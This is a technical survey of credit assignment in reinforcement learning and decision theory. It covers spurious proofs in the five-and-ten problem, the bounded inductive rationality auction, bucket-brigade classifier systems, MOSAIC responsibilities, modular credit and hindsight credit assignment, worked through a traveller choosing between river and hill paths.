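An agent with bandit feedback can keep any wrong estimate of an action it has stopped taking. A belief based on a spurious proof is even more stable. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and so takes the $5. The statement is then true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10. Searching longer for proofs doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious one.

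The usual remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. If it takes the 10 in 1% of rounds, it gets 10 about ten times in 1,000 rounds. Demski and Garrabrant add that this works only if the agent cannot predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might conclude that taking the 10 yields 10 in exploring rounds and 0 in all others. One way to prevent this is to make the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

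An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals as a rare random experiment, the theft may be profitable, because the interviewer could not foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But the interviewer would never hire a guard whose policy is to steal. The experiment therefore doesn't show the agent what happens to agents that steal predictably, which is what it needs to know.

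### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a reward only for the action the agent takes, which avoids the question of what reward an untaken action would have produced. In each round t, the agent chooses one of a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get as eₜ, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a rule that specifies a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ for that option in each round.

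Their criterion has two parts. The first is that the agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

(1/T) Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 as T goes to infinity

This alone would allow the agent to be timid, since an agent that always took a bad option and expected little would pass. The second part, *coverage*, rules this out. A hypothesis *outpromises* the agent in a round if hₜ is greater than eₜ. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to execute the option it recommends. The record of the hypothesis is its total reward minus its total promises over its tests:

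record = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the tests so far

The agent covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises it in only finitely many rounds, or if the record's values at those rounds fall towards minus infinity. An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in a class is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for that class. The class usually contains every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within a set time limit. The agent can disregard a hypothesis that promises little, but it must test infinitely often any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects.

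Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent exists by building one out of an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In each round, it bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even one with a terrible record can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits overestimation, because whenever the winning bid exceeds the reward, the difference comes out of the winner's account. With these allowances, the agent's average overestimate after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0016.

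The existence theorem shows that this works for any sequence of decisions and rewards if a program can list the hypotheses. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses, but it provably always needs more than any hypothesis in its class.

Another theorem concerns guaranteed payoffs. If in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and can efficiently compute Lₜ, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. The reward is at least Lₜ every time the agent tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record never drops below zero. By coverage, it can then outpromise the agent in only finitely many rounds, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ. Since the agent does not overestimate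 in the long run, its average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.

### The auction faces the two bills

In the five-and-ten problem, let 10 dollars be a reward of 1 and 5 dollars a reward of 0.5. Hypothesis 1 recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, and hypothesis 2 recommends the 10 and promises 1. Both bid zero in the first round. Suppose hypothesis 1 wins the tie. The agent takes the 5, and from then on hypothesis 1 has enough to bid its full 0.5. Hypothesis 2 has only its allowance, so it bids 0.25 in round 2, 0.375 in round 3 and about 0.46 in round 4. In round 5 it bids about 0.52 and wins. The agent takes the 10 and receives 1, so hypothesis 2 has enough to bid its full 1 in every later round, and the agent never takes the 5 again.

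The spurious belief that the 10 would pay 0 has no influence here, because a hypothesis makes a promise only about the option it recommends. The belief can enter the auction only as a recommendation to take the 10 with a promise of 0, and that bid cannot beat 0.5. The agent could justify its habit of taking the 5 only if tests of the 10 had failed, and every test succeeds. The guaranteed-payoff theorem implies the same result for any agent that meets the criterion, however it works inside. Since the 10 pays 1 whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the 10 in almost every round.

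Dropping counterfactual rewards also changes what counts as doing well. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the predictor is reliable, people who take only the closed box leave with a million dollars and people who take both leave with a thousand, even though taking both looks a thousand dollars better if you hold the contents of the closed box fixed. Drescher recommends taking only the closed box, and an agent that meets the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to do so.

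They also construct a variant in which minimising regret leads to the lowest possible reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1 with p unchanged. An agent that always takes option 2 earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because never taking option 1 lowers both payoffs to 0.25. Decision theorists still disagree about what is rational in such problems. For credit assignment, the example shows that a counterfactual outcome depends on what the agent holds fixed when it imagines acting otherwise.

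### What the solution costs

The auction needs repeated decisions, possibly a great many. The agent took the 10 in round 5 because the right hypothesis was second on the list. If the hypothesis had been third, with the same allowances, it would have needed about 50 rounds to outbid a steady 0.5, and if it had been tenth, about 3 × 10²¹. Different allowances would change these figures, but the theorems guarantee nothing for any finite number of rounds.

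Tests can also do harm. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and the first hypothesis on the list predicts a reward of 1 for an option that gives 0. The auction executes the bad option no more than about 20 times in 10,000 rounds, because each failure drains that hypothesis's account. The average loss is tiny if each failure loses only one round's reward. But if the bad option is wading across a flooded river, the first test may kill the agent. The formal setting leaves this out, since rewards always lie between 0 and 1 and another round always follows. The theory also judges an option only by its reward in the current round, so any damage a test does to later choices does not count against the hypothesis that recommended it.

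### Does learning require a belief in free will?

Many learners use counterfactual outcomes. In *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rehn (2021) thinks this explains why people believe in free will. His example of failed temporal credit assignment is an investor who blames the tie he chose in the morning for a fall in the market overnight. To learn efficiently, an agent has to work out whether the outcome would still have happened if it had acted differently. So it simulates a past in which it did something else, and nothing inside the simulation causes that different choice. People run such simulations constantly, and Rehn suggests this is why they feel they really could have acted otherwise.

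He thinks looking back conflicts with determinism more clearly than planning does. When a person plans, considering an option is one of the causes of what she does next. When she looks back, she already knows which action she took and imagines that she took another.

The same thing goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent knows its action and has to reason about a different one. Looking back, the traveller is certain that she took the river. The probability of any result given that she took the hill is therefore undefined (0/0), and "if I took the hill, I found gold" is logically true just because she did not take the hill. So Rehn is right that hindsight needs more than ordinary conditionals. A causal world model can provide it by changing the action and ignoring whatever caused the real one.

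Her simulation would run the same way, and she would learn just as much from it, whether or not her choice was already fixed that morning. So none of this shows that she could really have chosen the hill. Rehn would agree, since he thinks people's model of themselves is useful but probably false.

Rehn's argument is weaker where it moves from simulating an alternative to believing one was free to choose it. A chess program can review a lost game by trying a different twentieth move, using only the position and the rules. It does not have to represent itself as having been free to play that move. Rehn allows for this when he writes that learners must believe they have free will "or at least act as if" they do. If acting as if is enough, credit assignment explains the simulations but not the belief. He cites experiments by Alquist and colleagues (2015) that link belief in free will to counterfactual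 thinking, but this link doesn't show that credit assignment produces the belief.

Learning is also possible without counterfactuals. REINFORCE adjusts a policy using only the rewards of executed actions, and the auction doesn't use the rewards that untaken options would have produced. Both may need many more trials. Rehn's claim is about efficient learning, so these examples limit the claim but don't refute it.

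Rehn proposes a separate measure, *value freedom*, for everyday talk of free choices. It measures how evenly matched the options seem to the agent, by converting the estimated values of the available actions into probabilities and taking their entropy, the uncertainty about the choice in bits. Two equally good options give 1 bit. If someone threatens to push you off a cliff unless you raise your arm, and you are therefore 99% likely to raise it, value freedom is about 0.08 bits. The traveller's values of 6.8 and 5 give about 0.59 bits. However, the result depends on the units, and would fall almost to zero if she multiplied all her values by ten. Rehn mentions this difficulty but sets it aside. A fully deterministic program can have high value freedom.

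### Simulation and consciousness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, went further and used the same problem to explain consciousness. *Why Are We Conscious?* (Hibbard, 2002) describes consciousness as a simulator with a memory that solves the temporal credit assignment problem. In a later paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he writes that consciousness evolved as the brain's ability to process experiences that are not currently occurring, whether remembered, imagined or a mixture of the two. In his account, brains first linked sensing to acting, then learned from rewards, and began to simulate because rewards often arrive long after the behaviour that earned them.

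This combines a claim about evolution with a claim about consciousness. The evolutionary claim is plausible, but credit assignment does not require a simulator, since temporal-difference learning handles delayed rewards without a world model. If simulation evolved for credit assignment, it would have spread because it made learning faster or more flexible. But simulation also helps an animal plan, and it could equally have spread for that reason.

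MuZero, a program that plans by searching ahead in a world model it has learned, is a possible counterexample to the claim about consciousness. In *The origin of consciousness*, Ginsburg and Jablonka note that it learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games, yet they consider it no more conscious than a washing machine. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a defender of Hibbard could answer that MuZero is slightly conscious, but would need an independent reason to think so. The facts about credit assignment describe how simulation helps an agent learn, and they would be the same if simulating involved no experience at all.

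*Why evolve consciousness?* (2022), a commentary, starts from the same problem. It proposes that brains compute many possible actions in parallel, and that a core function of consciousness is to signal to the whole brain which actions the body executed, so that neurons can adjust accordingly. Hibbard instead links consciousness to the simulated branches. An agent that simulates many actions and executes one has to keep track of both the simulated and the executed actions, so the need to assign credit does not favour either account.

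## Dividing one outcome among many internal models

Several kinds of program run many rules or models at once and divide the credit for a single outcome among them. They differ mainly in what they give credit for: being active before a reward, predicting correctly, or contributing part of a total.

### Rules that pay each other

John Holland proposed classifier systems in the 1970s, which are programs made of many simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A rule can move the body or post a message that sets off other rules. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes how such a system uses a kind of internal market to learn which rules to rely on.

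Every rule has a *strength*, a number that estimates how useful it is. The rules whose conditions hold make bids, and only the highest bidders act. Each bid is a fraction of the rule's strength, and the fraction is larger for rules with more specific conditions. When a rule acts, its strength falls by the amount of its bid, and the rules whose messages triggered it split that amount equally. All rules active when a reward arrives share it equally.

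Suppose the traveller has three such rules. The hut rule makes her ask about the water and posts the message "the path is dry". That message triggers the fork rule, which makes her take the river path and posts "on the river path". This second message triggers the path rule, which makes her follow the markers to the end, where she gets 10. Each rule starts with a strength of 20 and bids a quarter of its strength.

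| | Hut rule | Fork rule | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After 1 walk | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| After 2 walks | 20 | 21.25 | 28.75 |
| After 3 walks | 20.31 | 23.13 | 31.56 |
| After many walks | 40 | 40 | 40 |

On the first walk, every rule gives up its bid of 5. The hut and fork rules each get 5 back from the next rule, while the path rule gets the reward of 10. On the second walk, the stronger path rule bids 6.25, so the fork rule has a net gain. The hut rule first has a net gain on the third walk. All three strengths approach 40, where each rule gives up 10 and receives 10.

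On each walk, the fork rule's strength moves a quarter of the way towards the path rule's strength. This is a temporal-difference update with no discount and a learning rate of ¼. Later classifier systems changed the payments. Bull notes in *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* that the credit rule in one of these systems, ZCS, is very similar to Q-learning. Q-learning learns a value for each action in each state and moves it towards the reward plus the value of the best next action.

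Credit moves back only one rule per repetition, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward receives credit only after about n repetitions. Holland's remedy is a general rule that stays active for a whole plan, such as "going home". Because this rule is still active when the reward arrives, it makes a larger bid the next time the plan starts. That bid goes to the rule that started the plan, so the first rule gains credit on the second run, however long the plan is.

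The bidding also helps with structural credit assignment. A general rule such as "take the river path" is often wrong after heavy rain. If the system acquires a more specific rule, "after heavy rain, take the hill", it usually outbids the general one on wet days. Because the general rule does not act then, it is not penalized for mistakes it would have made, and both rules can survive.

### How a parasitic rule profits

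The traveller could also have a fourth rule, which posts "on the river path" whenever she sees the fork but causes no movement. Its message is the same as the fork rule's, so the path rule pays half its bid of 10 to each. If the new rule starts with a strength of 8, it pays 2 and receives 5, so its strength rises until it reaches 20, where it pays as much as it receives. The fork rule's strength falls from 40 to 20, and so does the hut rule's, because the fork rule now bids less.

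With two such parasites, the fork rule gets a third of 10 and its strength falls to about 13. A rule that takes the hill path, worth 5, settles at a strength of 20, so it would outbid the fork rule and the traveller would start taking the worse path. The parasites would then lose strength, because the path rule would no longer act and pass strength to them. But the fork rule would stay at 13, since a rule's strength changes only when it acts.

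Holland discusses a parasite that fails. Suppose the path rule also requires the river to be in sight. A parasite that posts its message where the river is out of sight loses its bid and gets nothing back, and after enough losses it can no longer compete. This argument works when the parasite and the useful rule act at different times. Holland calls the case in which they act together more interesting, but he does not pursue it.

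Parasitic rules helped to split the field, according to Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*. The "Pittsburgh" school stopped assigning credit to individual rules and instead bred whole sets of rules, keeping the sets that performed well. This removes the need to divide credit among rules, but it requires a separate trial of every set. Demski regards backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, as the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted. Backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each part of the network would change the final error, so a part that makes no difference gets no credit. This requires a formula for every step between the part and the error. When an agent acts, some of those steps happen in the outside world, and the agent usually has no formula for them.

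### Crediting the model that predicts best

A second approach comes from research on movement. Someone picking up a milk carton needs more force if it is full, which she may not know until she lifts it. In 1998 Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato suggested that the brain handles this with many pairs of models. In each pair, one model predicts what a movement command will do under particular conditions, and the other chooses commands that suit those conditions. They called the design MOSAIC, for "modular selection and identification for control". *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 2001) gives the mathematics and the first simulations.

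Each pair, or module, starts with a prior, which is its expected share of control judging by cues such as how the object looks. As the movement unfolds, the agent compares each module's prediction with what happened. If eᵢ is the error of module i, its responsibility is

λᵢ = priorᵢ × exp(−eᵢ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ priorⱼ × exp(−eⱼ²/2σ²)

The exponential is 1 for a perfect prediction and shrinks quickly as the error grows. σ sets how large an error must be before it counts heavily against a module. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and λᵢ is the probability that module i describes the current conditions, assuming exactly one module does.

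The agent multiplies each module's learning by its responsibility, so the modules that predicted the event best learn the most from it. It also uses the responsibilities to mix the modules' commands into one. If the module for full cartons has a responsibility of 0.8 and the module for empty ones 0.2, the arm applies 0.8 of the first force plus 0.2 of the second. This method works for forces but not for routes, because a traveller who averaged the directions of the river and the hill would walk into the bushes between them.

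Haruno and colleagues simulated an arm that had to follow a set path for 30 seconds while the object in its hand changed every five seconds. The three objects had masses of 1, 5 and 8 kg and differed in springiness and damping. At first the three modules predicted equally badly, each had a share of about a third, and the arm strayed far from its path. After 200 trials each module had specialised in one object, and their predictors implied masses of 1.002, 5.007 and 8.003 kg. The controllers were slightly less accurate (1.07, 5.01 and 7.87 kg) because their learning depended on how well the predictors divided up the objects.

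In another simulation, each object had its own visible shape. After training, the experimenters gave the heaviest object the shape of the lightest. Before the arm moved, the module for the light object took control because the shape gave it a higher prior. Soon after the movement began, that module's prediction errors outweighed its prior, and the module for the heavy object took over. The agent could correct its mistaken belief during a single action because it received observations throughout the movement rather than one final score.

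The simulations also show that a responsibility need not be the probability that a model is true. Haruno and colleagues trained four modules on four objects and then gave the arm a fifth, whose properties were a blend of the others, so none of the four models was correct for it. A calculation from the new object's mass, damping and springiness gave the right blend as 15%, 20%, 35% and 30%. The modules' average responsibilities were 14%, 25%, 33% and 28%, and together the modules handled the new object about as well as the familiar ones.

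The basic version required tuning σ by hand during training, and its modules sometimes switched for no good reason. An improved version estimates σ from the data and learns how often conditions change. When the objects changed every 200 steps, its error was between a third and a half of the basic version's. When the objects changed every 5 or 50 steps, the improved version did no better in some comparisons.

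### Adding rewards to the modules

*Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) applied the same idea to agents that learn from rewards. Each module predicts the next state and has its own estimate of value. After each step the agent computes one temporal-difference error δ, and module i learns from λᵢδ. A module therefore learns values mainly in the conditions it predicts well.

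The design was tested on a hunting game played on a 7-by-7 grid whose opposite edges join. In each trial, the prey moves in one of four diagonal directions, unknown to the hunter. Catching the prey adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. The agent had four modules, and each came to specialise in one direction. The number of steps the agent needed to catch the prey fell to near the theoretical minimum.

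An ordinary Q-learning agent did much worse, as did a version of the modular agent that computed responsibilities from errors in value rather than errors in the predicted state. Doya and colleagues suggest this is because the value estimates for all four directions are nearly the same when the prey is far away, since any catch is in the distant future. The prey's movement differs between directions from the first step, so an agent that predicts what it will see can often identify the right model long before any reward arrives.

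Specialisation takes time, and existing skills can suffer while it develops. In a second task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. It practised with a one-metre pendulum for 50 trials, and then some trials used a ten-metre one instead. At first the agent failed with the long pendulum and became worse with the short one, because the same modules were adjusting to both. After about 80 trials the modules began to specialise, and the agent mastered both.

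### Solving the river-path example

The traveller can use this method to interpret her reward of 2. She has one model for a dry path, which predicts a reward of 10, and one for a flooded path, which predicts 2. Suppose she learns only her reward, not the state of the path. Let σ be 4, so 2σ² is 32.

| | Dry model | Flooded model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Error | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
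| exp(−error²/32) | 0.135 | 1 |
| Prior × exponential | 0.081 | 0.4 |
| Responsibility | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of a dry walk changes by 0.5 × 0.17 × (−8), or about −0.7, from 10 to about 9.3. The value of a flooded walk stays at 2. If she still thinks the path is dry on 60% of days, the river is now worth 0.6 × 9.3 + 0.4 × 2, or about 6.4. The hill is worth 5, so she takes the river again, which is the right choice if her original beliefs were correct.

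A learner with a single value for the river path starts with that value at 6.8 and has an error of −4.8. At the same learning rate, the value falls to 4.4, and the learner switches to the hill after one unlucky day and stays there.

The comparison depends on the learning rate. With a rate below 0.375, the single-value learner would also have stayed with the river after one flood, but it would have adjusted more slowly to a lasting change.

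Her estimate of how often the path floods matters more. The calculation kept it at 0.4, but MOSAIC also trains its priors by moving them towards the responsibilities. If she moved the prior for a dry path halfway from 0.6 to 0.17, it would be 0.38, the river would be worth about 4.8, and she would take the hill after all. If she moved it less than about 44% of the way, she would stay with the river. If floods usually last for days, though, she should expect water tomorrow and avoid the river for a while. Doya and colleagues allow for such persistence by basing the next prior on the last responsibility. How much weight to give that responsibility depends on how the weather behaves, and she can learn almost nothing about that from one walk.

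The choice of σ also affects how much a model changes after outcomes in conditions it does not represent. The dry model's value fell by 0.7 because of a flood. If floods came four days in a row, each drop would be larger than the last, because a lower prediction fits a flood better and so is assigned a larger share of the error. The dry model's value would fall to 6.6 and the river's to about 4.8, even with the prior still at 0.6. With σ = 2, the dry model's share of the error from the first flood would be only 0.0005, and its value would barely change. But a small σ is risky early in learning, when no model is good and one that fits well by chance can take over conditions that another would have learned better. In the pendulum task, Doya and colleagues therefore started with a large σ and reduced it as the predictions improved.

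### When the wrong model gets the credit

Suppose the path was dry after all, but nettles have grown over it since her last visit, so a dry walk is now worth 2. Her simulation of the dry path was wrong, but every number in the table stays the same. The dry model gets a responsibility of 0.17 and a small correction, and she concludes that there was probably a flood.

A larger mistake would get an even smaller correction. If the dry model had predicted 14 instead of 10, its error would have been −12, its responsibility about 0.016, and its correction about 0.1. This keeps a good model from being distorted by events it isn't meant to predict, but it also leaves a bad model largely uncorrected.

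She can separate the two explanations by looking at the ground. Suppose the dry model predicts dry ground with probability 0.95 and the flooded model predicts it with probability 0.05. If she sees dry ground, the dry model's responsibility is (0.6 × 0.95)/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 0.97. The value of a dry walk then falls from 10 to about 6.1, the value of the river is about 4.5, and she rightly switches to the hill. The main method of Doya and colleagues likewise computes responsibility from the predicted state and uses the reward only to learn values.

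Looking at the ground does not help if she missed a turning. She sees dry ground, loses an hour in the reeds and gets a reward of 2. The dry model again has a responsibility of 0.97 and gets nearly all the blame, although its forecast for the path was correct. Because the shares must add up to 1, the formula cannot show that every model was wrong. If the reeds had reduced her reward to −6, the flooded model would have had a responsibility of 0.996 despite missing by 8, because the dry model missed by 16. To notice that something outside her models happened, she would have to look at the size of the errors before dividing by their sum.

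### Several goals and one body

MOSAIC assumes that one model, or one blend of models, explains what happened. But a person who walks down a pavement while avoiding obstacles and picking up litter has several goals, and meeting each one may bring part of the reward. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, study an agent with a separate module for each goal. The modules share one body, so the agent adds up their values for each action and usually chooses the action with the highest total. It then receives only the sum of the modules' rewards.

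Each active module keeps an estimate r̂ᵢ of its own reward and updates it after every step:

r̂ᵢ ← (1 − β) r̂ᵢ + β (G − Σ r̂ⱼ), with the sum over the other active modules

G is the total reward, and β sets how fast the estimates change. The bracket contains the reward left after subtracting the other modules' estimates of their own shares. The module then uses r̂ᵢ to learn its values by SARSA, a temporal-difference method that learns from the actions the agent executed rather than from the best ones available. A module needs this because the agent often takes a different action from the one that module ranks highest.

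The rule works only if the agent combines its goals in different ways. In one of Rothkopf and Ballard's tasks, picking up litter earns 4, staying on the walkway 0.8 and avoiding obstacles 1. If the litter and walkway modules always ran together and both started from zero, they would each settle at 2.4. These estimates would add up to the correct total of 4.8 but divide it wrongly, and more practice with the same pair would not reveal the error. Suppose the agent also runs litter with obstacles, for a total of 5, and walkway with obstacles, for a total of 1.8. Only the values 4, 0.8 and 1 fit all three totals. Changing tasks therefore makes credit easier to assign. In general, Rothkopf and Ballard require the combinations to be linearly independent, meaning that they supply enough different equations to determine every module's reward.

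The first test was a grid of 5 by 5 squares where the agent collected food and avoided a predator. Each episode lasted 50 steps and used three foods from a set of 15 and one predator from a set of five. The modules' estimates approached the true rewards with β between 0.01 and 0.2 but not with β = 0.5, probably because the combined corrections were too large. If four active modules each add half of the missing reward to their estimates, their total rises by twice the missing amount and ends as far above the true reward as it was below.

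The fastest version gave each module its own β, which was larger when the module was less certain of its estimate. The least certain module therefore learned most, whereas in MOSAIC the best predictor does. MOSAIC assumes that only one model describes the object in the hand, so the others should not learn from it. When every module contributes to the total, an error in the total most likely comes from the module whose estimate of its own reward is least certain.

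In the second test, a simulated person walked along a virtual pavement with 35 to 40 obstacles and about as many pieces of litter, choosing among five steering angles every 300 milliseconds. Each episode used two or three of the goals. The modules started with random reward estimates and received only the total reward, but after 1,000 episodes their estimates were close to the true values.

Rothkopf and Ballard also recorded where people looked in the same virtual setting. People looked at the centre of an object when they wanted to pick it up and at its edges when they wanted to avoid it, although the objects had the same shape. This suggests that people use separate visual routines for the two goals, but it does not test whether they divide rewards by this rule. The rule also requires that the designer supply the modules, that the total reward be the sum of the modules' rewards, and that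 each module have access to the sum of the others' estimates.

### Keeping feedback to one decision separate from the rest

Even when credit is divided correctly, correcting one part of the agent can do damage if it also changes other parts. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a burrito shop where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. Customers fall ill from bad meat and leave angry reviews. Only Remy should change what he does.

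Chang and colleagues call a method of credit assignment modular if, given what happened and the agent's current decision rules, the correction to one decision contains no information about the correction to another. They define information by the length of the shortest program that could produce the corrections. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so they instead draw a graph of every calculation the method performs and check whether any intermediate result feeds into the corrections for more than one decision.

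Policy-gradient methods fail this test. They represent decisions as probabilities that must add up to 1, so the same sum enters the correction for every action. Temporal-difference methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, because the corrections at different steps share reward sums. Methods that look only one step ahead pass if no two steps in the sequence lead to the same state. Keeping the decisions fully independent also requires separate parameters for each action, which rules out the usual design of one large network shared by all actions.

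By the same reasoning, MOSAIC's responsibilities would probably fail, since the formula divides all of them by one sum, though Chang and colleagues do not analyse that case. The coupling in MOSAIC has a purpose, because when one model explains an event well, the others should learn less from it.

A method that passes the test may still correct the wrong value first. In the burrito shop, a one-step method first lowers the value of Alfredo's wrapping, because the reviews arrive after he has finished. On later orders, the low value of a wrapped meat burrito lowers the value of adding meat. The value of heating a tortilla depends on the best next step, so Colette's part keeps its value once the shop has found that tofu works. The credit reaches Remy only after several orders, and only if the description of a burrito includes its filling. The bucket brigade has the same delay.

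Chang and colleagues tested whether independence helps in practice by comparing three programs on tasks of two or three decisions. In the first, the *cloned Vickrey society*, each action bids its estimated value. The highest bidder acts, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the highest bid at the next step. The bucket brigade is similar, except that the winner pays its own bid. The second program was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The third was a version of PPO with a separate network for each action, which separates the parameters but not the feedback.

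All three programs learned the original tasks at similar speeds, though PPO was somewhat slower than its divided version. The experimenters then altered each task so that only one decision had to change. The auction program adapted fastest in all nine cases. When the last of three decisions had to change, the auction program needed about a fourteenth as much experience as PPO. The divided version of PPO forgot the first two decisions, which were already correct, and had to relearn them.

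Another experiment weakens the case for independent feedback. The programs learned one task, then a second that used different actions, and then returned to the first. The auction program relearned the first task more than ten times faster than PPO, but the divided version of PPO was just as fast as the auction program. Separate networks were therefore enough to prevent forgetting here, even with shared feedback. All of these tasks were tiny, and the guarantee of independence covers only a single update; over many updates, each decision adjusts to the results of the others.

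## Crediting past actions with hindsight and counterfactuals

The traveller finishes a river walk on a dry day and gets a reward of 10. She had asked about the water at the hut, taken the river path at the fork, and stopped to retie a bootlace shortly before the end. All three actions came before the reward, but retying the lace did nothing to produce it. Several methods use a record like this one to estimate which of the executed actions contributed to the reward.

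Pignatelli and colleagues describe each of these methods as using a function that takes an action, its context and an outcome, and returns a number for the action's influence on that outcome. Credit assignment then means learning this function from experience. The simplest number to use is the action's value. Subtracting the state's value from this gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. If the traveller takes each path half the time, the fork is worth 5.9 to her, so the river has an advantage of 6.8 − 5.9 = 0.9. Action values are fairly easy to learn because they require only correlations between actions and rewards, but they can mislead the agent when the environment changes. Causal influence is more reliable but hard to learn from correlations alone.

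### Eligibility traces favour recent actions

A simple temporal-difference learner, like the bucket brigade, passes credit back only one step per repetition, so a reward at the end of a 100-step walk takes about 100 walks to affect the first step. *Eligibility traces*, which are part of Richard Sutton's TD(λ) method of 1988, speed this up. Each state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by a factor γλ at every later step, where λ lies between 0 and 1. After each step the agent updates all the states together:

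V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

Here e(s) is the trace of state s, δ is the temporal-difference error and α is the learning rate. With λ = 0, only the last state's value changes. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the value of every state on the walk gets the same correction.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and there is no discounting. Retying her lace one step before the final one gets the traveller's action a weight of 0.9, while choosing her path at the fork ten steps before it gets 0.35 and asking about the water at the hut thirty steps before it gets 0.04. Retying the lace therefore gets about 21 times as much credit as asking about the water. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) calls this way of assigning credit naive. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compare it to crediting a good grade to turning over the marked paper instead of to studying.

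The lace loses its undeserved credit over many walks, because the traveller earns just as much on days when it stays tied. Traces speed up learning when recent actions are the ones that matter, and slow it down when an early action matters and many irrelevant ones follow it.

Discounting has a similar effect on policy-gradient methods. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) rearrange the discounted form of REINFORCE to show that each reward gives less credit to actions further back in time. An action 100 steps before a reward gets 37% of the full credit with γ = 0.99 and 0.003% with γ = 0.9. Discounting reduces noise by removing nearly all the credit for long-delayed effects.

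### The probability of an action, given what happened later

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, replaced closeness in time with a comparison of two probabilities. One is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given what happened later. The other is the probability that its policy gave to the action beforehand:

ratio = P(a | s, later outcome) / π(a | s)

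If the outcome gives no information about which action the agent took, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely.

Suppose the traveller likes birds and chooses her path by tossing a coin. Over 100 walks, she takes each path 50 times. Cuckoos call on both sides of the valley, but herons live only by the river.

| | Hears a cuckoo | Sees a heron |
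|---|---|---|
| River walks with this event | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Hill walks with this event | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Probability of river, given the event | 20/40 = 0.5 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Ratio for the river path | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Ratio for the hill path | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0/0.5 = 0 |

Her choice of path did not change the chance of a cuckoo, but it doubled the chance of a heron compared with her usual mix of paths. By Bayes' rule, the ratio always equals P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s).

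To estimate what a path is worth, she multiplies each reward by the ratio for that path and averages over all her walks. If a heron is worth 5 to her, herons add 20 × 2 × 5 / 100 = 2 to the river path and nothing to the hill. If a cuckoo is worth 3, cuckoos add 40 × 1 × 3 / 100 = 1.2 to each path. These are the right answers, since a river walk has a 40% chance of each bird. The general reason is that the probability of the outcome cancels:

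Σ P(outcome | s) × [P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)] × reward = Σ P(outcome | s, a) × reward

The right-hand side is the reward the agent expects after action a. A single walk improves her estimates for both paths, because a cuckoo heard by the river is also evidence about hill walks.

The ratio depends on the policy as well as the world. If she took the river nine times out of ten, the river's ratio for seeing a heron would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If she always took it, every ratio for the river would be 1, and she could not tell from her records whether the path mattered.

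In a large problem, an agent can't count walks like this. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agent can instead train a network to predict an action from the state in which it was taken and a later state. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the action taken as the label. The paper leaves open how to learn the action probabilities efficiently from limited data. Errors matter most for rare actions, because the ratio divides by the policy's probability for the action. If that probability is 0.01, an estimate that is too high by 0.05 raises the ratio by 5.

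### Too much detail in the later state

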